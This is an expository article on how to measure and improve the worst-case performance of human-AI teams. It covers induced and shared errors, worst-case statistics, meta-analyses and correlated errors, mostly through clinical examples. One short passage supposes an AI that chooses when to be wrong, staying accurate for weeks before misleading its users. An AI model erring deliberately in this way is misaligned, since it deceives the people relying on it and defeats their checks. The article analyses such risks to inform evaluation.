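# The worst-case performance of human-AI teams and how to improve it

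## Human-AI teams and what their worst case means

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task and judged by their joint result. Examples include a radiologist and a detection program reading scans together, or a driver and a car that does part of the steering. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that developers should test such teams directly, because testing the AI alone misses both the risks and the benefits that come from people using it.

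Studies usually report a human-AI team's average performance, which is its mean result across all the cases, users and conditions tested. Worst-case performance is the team's result in the worst of a stated set of conditions. A team can improve on average and still do much worse in particular situations, especially when the AI is wrong and the person follows its advice.

On a hospital ward, for example, nurses record each patient's heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and an early warning score combines these into one number for the risk that the patient is getting worse. *Exploring Ward Registered Nurses' Emotional Responses When Caring for Clinically Deteriorating Patients* describes how staff call for help when the number reaches a set threshold, or when a patient worries them despite a low score. The nurse and the score tend to be wrong about different patients. The score depends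 on measurements that staff may enter late, and *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that clinicians often see subtle signs of decline before the recorded data show them. However, a busy nurse can overlook a slow change in the measurements that a calculation detects immediately.

### Three ways to share the work

On the ward, the AI advises and the person decides. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) calls this augmentation and reserves "collaboration" for a sustained back-and-forth that ends in a decision.

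A hospital could also use a routing or deferral rule to divide the cases between the model and a nurse. The model would clear the patients it rates as plainly safe and pass the doubtful ones to the nurse. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) uses the term "cooperative control" for a related arrangement in which each party does its own part of a larger job.

Both parties can also act at once in a shared task, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system turn the same steering wheel. *HCHAC* calls this shared control and points out that it brings a new problem, coordinating their actions. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) adds that in a task with many steps, the question of who should have control can come up again at each step, and the value of bringing in the partner changes as the task goes on.

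These arrangements fail in different ways. When the AI advises, the person is the last check, and the bad cases are those in which the person doesn't catch the AI's mistake. When a rule assigns each case to either the person or the AI, nobody reviews the decision, so the danger is that a case goes to the wrong one. When they share a task, both can be competent and still fail together. For example, a driver may swerve around a cyclist while the system steers back into the lane.

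### Two baselines, and the errors between them

To judge a team one has to know how its members do without each other. That gives two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. Write H, A and T for the error rates of the human, the AI and the team. The team achieves complementarity if it does better than both:

T < min(H, A)

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it this way for any average loss, where a loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong answer. They also point out that a team can meet the condition and still perform badly, since two very poor predictors meet it if they do even slightly better together.

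Suppose a nurse judges whether each of 100 patients needs urgent help, a score separately classifies the same patients, and the nurse then judges them again with the score in view. The figures are invented.

| Nurse alone | Score | Nurse with score | Patients | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 70 | agreement on the right answer |
| wrong | right | right | 12 | nurse follows right advice |
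| wrong | right | wrong | 3 | nurse rejects right advice |
| right | wrong | right | 6 | nurse rejects wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | induced error |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 | shared error |

The nurse alone makes 20 errors, the score alone 15 and the team 12, so this team achieves complementarity. If it had made 17, it would still have beaten the nurse, but the hospital would have done better to use the score alone. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call that outcome automation. They call it impairment when the unaided person is more accurate than both the AI and the team. In their model, the outcome depends a lot on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. For example, a fast pulse may both worry the nurse and raise the score, and a nurse who treats these as two independent warnings counts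 the pulse twice.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, sets a stricter baseline by taking the better of the two answers in each case and then averaging. For the 100 patients, this baseline is 5 errors rather than 15, because the nurse and the score were both wrong on only 5 patients. A team that always ends up with one of their two answers can't make fewer than 5 errors, and Ferrario proves that this limit holds in general. The baseline is an ideal, since nobody on the ward knows at the time which answer is right, but it shows that the team could have avoided 7 of its 12 errors by using answers it already had.

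Those 7 errors come from reliance, which is how much a person follows the AI's output. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. The nurse rejected right advice for 3 patients and, for the other 4, gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice.

An induced error is a case that the person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the AI. A shared error is one that the person and the AI would each get wrong on their own. It's easy to confuse the two, because in both the AI is wrong and so is the final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and their comparison shows that the field's older convention files both under "over-reliance". By that convention the nurse over-relied 9 times. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same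 word only where a right first answer changes after wrong advice, which gives 4. The difference matters for the remedy. A nurse who learns to resist the score could rescue the 4 patients, but would still misjudge the other 5, since there the nurse's own view was wrong too. (The table leaves out two rarer combinations: a team can stumble on a case both members had right, or recover one both had wrong.)

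Finding induced errors takes care because researchers can't directly observe what the person would have done alone. They can ask for an answer before showing the advice, or give the same cases to other people without the AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses the second method, counting the wrong recommendations that assisted reviewers accepted in cases that unassisted reviewers got right. Both methods have limits. Asking first may make people hold on to their answer, and comparing different people mixes the effect of the AI with differences between reviewers. The formal measure is counterfactual harm, which is how often a person who succeeds alone would have failed with the system.

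Shared errors are harder to notice on the job because agreement between the nurse and the score looks like confirmation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure the tendency to err together by the correlation between the two parties' errors. If the nurse's 20 errors and the score's 15 were independent, both would be wrong about roughly 3 patients. Here both are wrong about 5, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.14.

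Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from earlier research on automation that separates errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. A nurse who sees a grey, sweating patient and takes no action because the score is low has probably shown the bias. But an induced error doesn't prove automation bias, because the score in the example is right more often than the nurse, and someone with no other evidence could sensibly follow it and sometimes be wrong.

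Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to remain aware of the bias. The article does not limit how often overseers may follow a wrong output. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, lists the start of the high-risk rules as December 2027 for one list of uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

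### Worst over what?

"Worst case" has no meaning until one says over what. The same 100 patients give very different answers depending on how one splits them.

One choice is to group patients by whether the AI score is right. The team is right for 88 of the 100 patients overall, including 82 of the 85 (96%) whose score is right but only 6 of the 15 (40%) whose score is wrong. The nurse alone would have been right for 10 of those 15. The wrong scores can be further divided into false alarms and missed deteriorations, which have very different consequences for a patient.

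Another way is to split cases by type, such as patients just out of surgery or patients with chronic lung disease, whose normal readings would be alarming in anyone else. Ferrario describes earlier work that divides cases into "regimes", types of case in which the human, the AI and the team each have a single loss rate. That work assumes the team's loss always lies between those of its two members, so the team can't beat its better member on any one type. It gains by relying more on the nurse for some types and more on the score for others. The team's loss on its worst type may therefore still be lower than the nurse's loss on her worst type and the score's loss on its worst type.

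Performance can also be split by individual user. A score that helps nine nurses may mislead the tenth, who is new, overworked or inclined to trust numbers. A related problem is that an AI that cooperates well with the people it trained with may do badly with a stranger who has other habits. This matters most in shared tasks, where each has to anticipate the other. Researchers call cooperation with a new teammate, without prior coordination, ad hoc teamwork. Some strangers are weak players with whom no AI would do well, so researchers often look at regret, the gap between the best result achievable with a given partner and the actual result.

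The harshest choice is to assume that the AI chooses its errors, rather than making them by accident as in the cases so far. If a score is wrong on 15 patients out of 100, it is 85% accurate whether those patients are random or are the ones the nurse has had no time to look at, but it will do far more damage in the second case. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) comes close to this by testing a drone team that receives systematically misleading guidance. But people can learn to ignore a system that is always wrong, whereas one that chooses when to be wrong can first be right for weeks.

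A worst-case claim about a human-AI team is informative only if it specifies the set of conditions it covers, and if a better team could achieve a better worst case over that set. The minimum over every patient, nurse and possible error doesn't meet the second requirement. Some patients collapse without any warning sign that a nurse or a machine could have detected, and every team scores zero on them, so the minimum is zero however good the team is.

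### Three measures

Call the set of conditions C and the team's score in condition c s(c), with higher scores better.

- The minimum over conditions is the lowest single score: min s(c) over all c in C.
- The worst-group mean first sorts the conditions into groups, averages the scores within each group, and takes the lowest average: min over groups g of the mean of s(c) for c in g.
- Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. Put the n scores in order, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, choose a fraction α, and average the lowest k = αn of them: (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k. With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and with α = 1/n it is the minimum.

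In a hypothetical example, ten nurses all use the same score, and each nurse is one condition. The six on days make the right decision for 98, 96, 94, 92, 88 and 60% of their patients, and the four on nights for 84, 80, 76 and 72%. The mean over all ten is 84%, and the minimum is 60%. The day group averages 88% and the night group 78%, so the worst-group mean is 78%. With α at one fifth, conditional value at risk is the mean of the two lowest results, 60% and 72%, which is 66%.

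The weakest nurse works days, in the better group, so the worst-group mean leaves that nurse out. Suppose the hospital installs a new version of the score that raises nine nurses' performance by 2 points and lowers the weakest nurse's by 10.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten nurses | 84 | 84.8 |
| Minimum over nurses | 60 | 50 |
| Worst-group mean (day or night) | 78 | 80 |
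| Conditional value at risk, worst fifth | 66 | 62 |

The mean and the worst-group mean improve, while the other two measures get worse. All four results are correct. The worst-group mean suits a hospital concerned about its night shift, but it depends on someone having chosen the right groups. Conditional value at risk needs no groups, but it requires a choice of α and doesn't by itself show which users are badly served. It also works poorly on single right-or-wrong decisions. If a team errs on 12 patients in 100, its worst tenth consists entirely of errors, so it scores zero on this measure, the same as a team that errs on 30.

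The minimum also has a statistical weakness, because it depends on the score in one condition, which can be low because of bad luck as well as bad performance. If all ten nurses were right for 84% of patients in the long run, but the hospital tested each on only 25 patients, the lowest of the ten scores would typically be about 72%. A claim about the minimum therefore needs enough cases in every condition, not just a large total.

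## How average scores hide the cases where teams fail

When an AI advises a person, the team's accuracy depends on how often the team is right when the AI is right, and how often it is right when the AI is wrong:

P(team right) = P(AI right) × P(team right | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(team right | AI wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the AI is usually right, the cases where it is wrong carry little weight, so the team can do very badly on them without lowering its total much.

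Suppose a person judges 1,000 cases with advice from an AI that is right on 900 of them. Without the advice, the person would be right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI was right. With the advice, the person is right on 97% of the cases the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong.

| | Cases | Errors by the person alone | Errors by the person with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 180 | 27 |
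| AI wrong | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 200 | 97 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90.3%. The team narrowly achieves complementarity, since the AI alone would have made 100 errors. But on the cases the AI gets wrong, errors rise from 20 to 70, and at least 50 of those 70 must be induced errors.

The overall score does not show this. A more sceptical person might be right on 92% of the cases where the AI is right and 75% of the cases where it is wrong, which also comes to 90.3%. That person would make only 25 errors where the AI is wrong, but the two people would look equally good in a report that gave only totals.

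The example assumes the person finds both groups of cases equally easy. In practice, more of the errors on the cases the AI gets wrong may be ones the person would have made alone. Researchers therefore need to measure how people score on those cases without the AI to know how much harm it does.

### How much the extra errors have to cost

The AI in the example prevents 153 errors and adds 50. Whether it helps overall depends on how harmful those errors are. Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm on an AI-right case and c units on an AI-wrong case. The person's errors then do 180 + 20c units of harm without the AI and 27 + 70c with it. These totals are equal when 153 = 50c, or c = 3.06. The AI therefore does more harm than good once an error on an AI-wrong case is more than about three times as harmful as an error on an AI-right case.

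The ratio could plausibly be that high, because overlooking a patient whose decline the early warning score has missed can be far worse than making an unnecessary visit to someone else. But the ratio could also be below 1, for instance if most of the score's mistakes are false alarms.

Whether the AI's help does net harm also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI was right on 990 of the 1,000 cases, and the same person was still 97% accurate when it was right and 30% accurate when it was wrong. The AI would prevent about 168 errors and add 5, so an error on an AI-wrong case would have to be about 34 times as harmful as any other before the help did net harm. A more accurate AI therefore makes the help much more worthwhile, but it also makes the remaining weakness harder to detect. If training raised the person's accuracy on AI-wrong cases from 30% to 80%, the team's overall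 accuracy would rise by 5 percentage points with the first AI but by only half a point with the better one. Most trials are too small to detect a half-point change.

An AI can also be less accurate in a new place than it was in the trial, perhaps because the patients are different. If people kept following it as before, the team in the example would do worse than the person alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 75%, although people might become more careful if they noticed the AI making more mistakes. The two conditional figures show this risk, but the trial's average of 90.3% doesn't.

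A team's performance can depend heavily on whether the AI's advice is good or bad. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which nurses and nursing students did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

### What the pooled experiments show

The largest bodies of evidence on human-AI teams are meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. These were calculated as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard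 deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The teams did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than the better of the two members alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the outcomes the experimenters measured, it would have been better on average to use only the stronger member.

Teams fell short of their better member by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, but beat the better member by 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and isn't significantly different from zero, though the difference between the two types of task is significant. About 85% of all the effect sizes came from decision tasks, so the overall loss mostly reflects those tasks.

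It mattered even more which member was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI alone, the team beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used an AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks:

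| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The formula at the start of the section shows that the bird team was right on at least 63% of the images that the AI got wrong. Even if the team was right on every image that the AI got right, those account for only 73 of its 90 percentage points, so the other 17 must come from the 27% of images that the AI got wrong. The hotel total gives no such guarantee. A team would score 69% if it was right on 90% of the reviews that the AI got right and 12% of those that the AI got wrong, but also if those figures were 80% and 39%. The first team would have a serious problem with wrong advice, while the second would be ignoring a lot of right advice.

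Pooling the experiments doesn't recover this information, because an effect size only compares average scores. The pooled average also covers very different situations. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in how teams compare with their better member reflects something other than sampling error, so the average loss of 0.23 poorly predicts how any particular team will do.

They also point out that many of the experiments used a single measure of overall accuracy, which ignores how much harm different errors do. In radiology or bail decisions, a rare error can be extremely harmful. It may be worth keeping a person involved who reduces the number of such errors, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. That argument needs evidence that the person does catch these errors. In the example of 1,000 cases, the person corrects 30 of the AI's 100 errors but adds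 27 new ones, so it would matter a great deal which 30 the person corrected.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer synthesis of studies on generative AI. It uses AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data, and it adds new studies as they appear. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. As in 2024, teams did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better member, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This loss looks bigger than the one in 2024, but it may not be, because the two confidence intervals overlap a lot.

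Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The others can show that an AI helped people, but not whether the people improved on what the AI could do alone. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also warn that the experiments vary too much for the pooled figures to be very informative about a particular application. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

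### Gains and losses in the same product

An average can also combine a team's strengths and weaknesses within one piece of work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could chat, edit text and choose or generate images. Each team had 40 minutes to produce as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report.

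A separate group of people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads from human-AI teams scored about 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than ads from pairs of people. The raters said they were about equally likely to click on either kind. Someone who looked only at the click rating would conclude that working with an AI instead of a person made no difference.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which showed them 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in the click rate, the cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. They also estimated that the human-AI teams' better text raised their click rate by about 1%, while their weaker images had almost no effect on it. The better text lowered the cost per click by an estimated 2.6 cents and the weaker images raised it by 2.0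 cents, on an average cost of $7.53.

The evidence that gains and losses cancelled out is stronger in the ratings than in the market, where neither effect on cost was statistically significant. The overall comparison of click rates was also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6% worse to 4% better for the human-AI teams, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of 1%. Because nobody made ads alone, it also can't show whether the teams achieved complementarity.

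Ratings of single ads also don't measure how similar the ads are to each other. Human-AI teams wrote more similar text than pairs of people did. If a phrase shared by many of the ads put readers off, those ads would fail together.

### Why ordinary trials miss rare failures

Reporting results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong would fix much of this, but only if the trial contains the bad cases, which it often doesn't. If a team fails badly once in 1,000 cases, a trial with 200 cases has an 82% chance of seeing no such failure.

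There is a simple way to work out what a clean result proves. If each case has the same probability p of a failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials with more than 30 participants and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't prove a treatment is free of them. Researchers can choose a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains for small safety studies. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

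By this rule, a team needs 3,000 cases without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000, and 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Experiments on human-AI teams are much smaller. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues mention one experiment that estimated accuracy from 500 images and another that used 15. If a team had no failures on 500 images, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.6%, or about one in 170.

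The bound is much weaker for the images that matter most, those where the AI is wrong and the person could follow it. If the AI is wrong on a tenth of the images, a set of 500 contains about 50 of these. Even if the team got all 50 right, its failure rate on such images could still be as high as 6%. A set of 15 would contain only one or two, too few to estimate that rate.

Adding more participants doesn't solve the problem. If 50 nurses each judge the same 20 patients, the trial has 1,000 decisions but only 20 patients. A type of patient that isn't among the 20 goes untested, however many nurses take part. Applying the rule of three to the 1,000 decisions would give a bound of 0.3%, which is far too optimistic because the decisions aren't independent. The 2024 meta-analysis has a related weakness, which Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. It gives more weight to experiments with more precise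 results across participants, but doesn't account for how many images or cases each participant saw.

The rule says only what a clean trial can't exclude. The true failure rate may be far below 3/n, or even zero.

### Reliable on average, unreliable on some questions

Models working alone show a similar gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

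The researchers then used six attempts at each question to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and small differences in ordinary accuracy became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%), but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right (63.0% against 92.4%).

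If errors were random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would answer a question correctly on all 16 attempts only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it tended to get wrong on every attempt. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions a model always failed and half to questions it sometimes failed.

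Questions that a model always fails are a particular problem for a person working with it, because asking again doesn't reveal the mistake. Trying similar questions may not help either. In one group of four variants of a question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in a combined 11 of 324. A user who had tried only those three would have had good reason to trust the model on the fourth.

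These figures overstate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development. It is also unknown how often a person would get 16 out of 16, because each volunteer saw only one variant from each group and answered it only once.

### When the average is the right guide

For many decisions, the average is still the best measure. If all errors are about equally harmful, only their number matters, and the average predicts that number well over many cases. In the example of 1,000 cases, rejecting the AI would avoid the 50 extra errors on AI-wrong cases but add 153 errors on the others, which would be a bad decision if all errors were equally harmful.

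Advertising comes close to this situation. A company shows its ads millions of times, a weak ad wastes a little money, and the company can replace it the next day. Ju and Aral say their findings may not carry over to decisions where errors are costly and irreversible.

Averages are also easier to measure precisely. With 1,000 independent cases, the margin of error on the team's 90.3% average is about 2 percentage points. The margin on its 30% score for cases where the AI is wrong is about 9 points, because there are only 100 such cases. A developer who compares two designs only on their worst cases may choose one that scored higher by chance.

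Averages can still be useful when some errors are worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measures that weight each kind of error by its expected cost, and the calculation with c above is a simple version. A weighted average works well if people know how bad each kind of error is and how often each kind of case will occur, but before deployment they often know neither. The hundred cases where the AI is wrong might be three hundred in another hospital, and there is no agreed weight for a missed emergency.

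Adding up gains and losses also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. If the 1,000 cases are patients, the 153 the AI saves from an error are different people from the 50 who suffer one because of it. A hospital may decide that the exchange is worth making, but it needs to know about those 50 patients to make that decision.

A large number of cases makes the total predictable only if the errors are largely independent. If every ward in a hospital group uses the same score to assess patients, all of them may misjudge the same type of patient in the same week. More wards then mean more errors of the same kind, and the group's results can be far worse than the average suggested.

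## Errors that people and models share

A person who checks an AI's answers can correct only the mistakes they wouldn't have made themselves. If the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases, the person will catch far fewer mistakes than you would expect from their separate accuracy figures.

Write e_H and e_A for the error rates of the person and the AI, and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The chance that both are wrong on a case is:

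P(both wrong) = e_H × e_A + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_A(1 − e_A))

The first term is the chance that both judges would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds. Guo and colleagues use the formula in a particular model of confidence, but it holds for any two judges because it follows from the definition of correlation.

Suppose the person is wrong on 20% of cases and the AI on 10%. The first term is then 0.02 and the square root is 0.12.

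| Correlation | Both wrong | AI errors the person would catch | Accuracy when they agree (yes/no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 91% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 89% |

Neither the person's accuracy nor the AI's changes from row to row, but as the correlation rises, the person goes from catching most of the AI's errors to catching none. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. With a correlation of 0.5, an answer they agree on is hardly more likely to be right than the AI's answer alone, which is right 90% of the time. The table stops at 0.67, the highest possible correlation here, because the two can't both be wrong more often than the AI is.

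These figures assume that the person sticks to their own judgement. Advice that talks people out of right answers makes the check weaker still.

### Why both miss the same cases

Some cases are hard for both people and models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or oven, and gave the same photographs to five image classifiers. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise, which made the task harder for both. Other researchers call this dataset ImageNet-16H.

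Degraded cases can produce a substantial correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, even if the two have nothing else in common. Suppose a fifth of all photographs are badly blurred. The person gets 80% of the blurred photographs and 5% of the clear ones wrong, while the AI gets 40% and 2.5% wrong. Overall, the person errs on 20% of photographs and the AI on 10%. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 6.5% of all photographs, nearly all of them blurred, and the correlation between their errors is 0.375.

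The same misleading cue can also fool both people and models. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people judging the output of language models relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations. A model trained on such judgements may come to favour the same features. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes how people working under time pressure misjudge some answers, and how training on their judgements passes the errors on to the AI. It doesn't estimate how much of the correlation between human and AI errors arises this way.

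### How strong the correlation is

Shi and colleagues also made the largest of these measurements, using judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. A committee of three people, voting without AI help, was wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22.0%. The committee was therefore right on only 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, rather than the 62.5% expected from independent errors.

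The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so both error rates are higher than in much everyday work. They also accepted datasets in which up to a tenth of the official answers might be wrong, so some recorded shared errors may be cases where the people and the model were both right.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured the same kind of correlation on 999 images, in a test of whether people and models can detect synthetic legal evidence. In all three datasets, the correlation between people and models was lower than the correlation among models.

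| Study | Person and model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, distorted photographs | about 0.4 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| *Can You Trust What You See?*, legal images | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Shi and colleagues, safety questions | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The photograph figures can't be used in the joint-error formula, because Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation between underlying confidence scores rather than between errors. Their classifiers are also several generations older than today's models.

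Even if people's and models' errors are only moderately correlated, combining their answers gains little when one party is much weaker. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

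### Is there a correlation above which combining can't help?

Guo and colleagues argue that when the correlation between a person's errors and a model's exceeds a threshold, no rule based only on their answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two. A team that picks one of two answers can improve on its better member only when the two disagree, and it needs some clue about who is right. Guo and colleagues use confidence as that clue. They argue that as the correlation rises, more of the remaining disagreements are cases where both members are unsure, so confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

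When two equally accurate judges do barely better than guessing on yes/no questions, the threshold is about equal to their accuracy, roughly 0.5. With K possible answers, Guo and colleagues divide the threshold by √(K − 1), so 16 possible answers reduce it to about a quarter. The theory assumes that each judge's evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread whichever answer is true. It doesn't cover discussions that lead the two judges to an answer neither had before.

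The prediction was checked on 4,000 person-classifier pairs from ImageNet-16H. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% in accuracy on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2% to 0.8%.

The data fit the prediction, but the claim of impossibility is doubtful. The published formula for the correlation threshold holds only when accuracy is near chance. For two judges who are each 80% accurate, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The accompanying explanation puts the threshold at 0.8.

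A standard calculation also conflicts with the claim. Suppose two equally able judges each have evidence with bell-curve noise, and the correlation between the two noises is r. Averaging their evidence multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 + r)/2, which reduces it unless r is exactly 1. A confidence-based rule can do this averaging because each judge's confidence shows how strong their evidence is. With r = 0.8, two judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach about 81%, a gain that an experiment could miss. The threshold is therefore better treated as a sign that gains will be tiny than as a proven limit.

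The earlier theory by Steyvers and colleagues doesn't support a single cutoff either. In their model, a higher correlation hurts a human-machine pair only if the two are similar enough in ability. If one is much weaker, its errors can reveal noise that also affects the stronger one, and a good combination rule can subtract that noise.

### When the AI's quality is uncertain

Subtracting shared noise requires knowing how a person's errors relate to the model's, which users of a new model rarely know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person is guaranteed to do better with an AI's forecast than without it, however good or bad the AI is within stated limits.

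Their rule first removes the part of the AI's forecast that the person's own forecast already predicts. It then adds a small, cautious multiple of what is left. If the AI's forecasts have at least some positive relation to the truth, and its errors have a zero or negative correlation with the person's, this always helps. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee exists only when

γ < δ × (1 − R²)

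Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's forecast explains. The guarantee allows less shared error when the person forecasts better. For a person who explains half of the variation, γ must be less than half of δ, but for an expert who explains 90%, it must be less than a tenth.

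The exact limit assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the penalty grows with the square of the error. It also assumes that the person knows everything about the two forecasts except how closely the AI's forecast tracks the truth. Byun and Wilder extend the result for negative correlation to other kinds of error. They compare the team with the person alone, so a team can meet the condition and still do worse than the AI alone.

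The restriction comes from the person's uncertainty about how both forecasts relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder also prove that if the person knows this relationship exactly, any AI forecast that adds information can help, even with positively correlated errors.

They then measured the correlation on two sets of forecasts. It was 0.963 between experts and GPT-5 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and 0.216 with GPT-5-mini on predictions about the results of 43 social science experiments. Both correlations are positive, so neither model met the easier condition.

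The ForecastBench figure should be treated with caution because both the experts and the model did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Their mean squared errors were 0.514 and 0.451, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Yes/no questions also tend to produce high error correlations automatically, because when an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% guessed too low. If two people knew nothing and their answers varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96 if half the events happened. The theorem avoids this problem because it concerns errors with the outcome held fixed.

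The same effect may inflate the average correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research.

A relationship measured on some subjects may also not hold for new ones. Byun and Wilder used all topics but one to fit a rule for combining the forecasts, then tested it on the remaining topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the rule's error was about six times that of a rule fitted on the topic itself. For ForecastBench questions about closing prices, the rule fitted on other topics did better than the one fitted on closing prices.

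### Asking models to err differently

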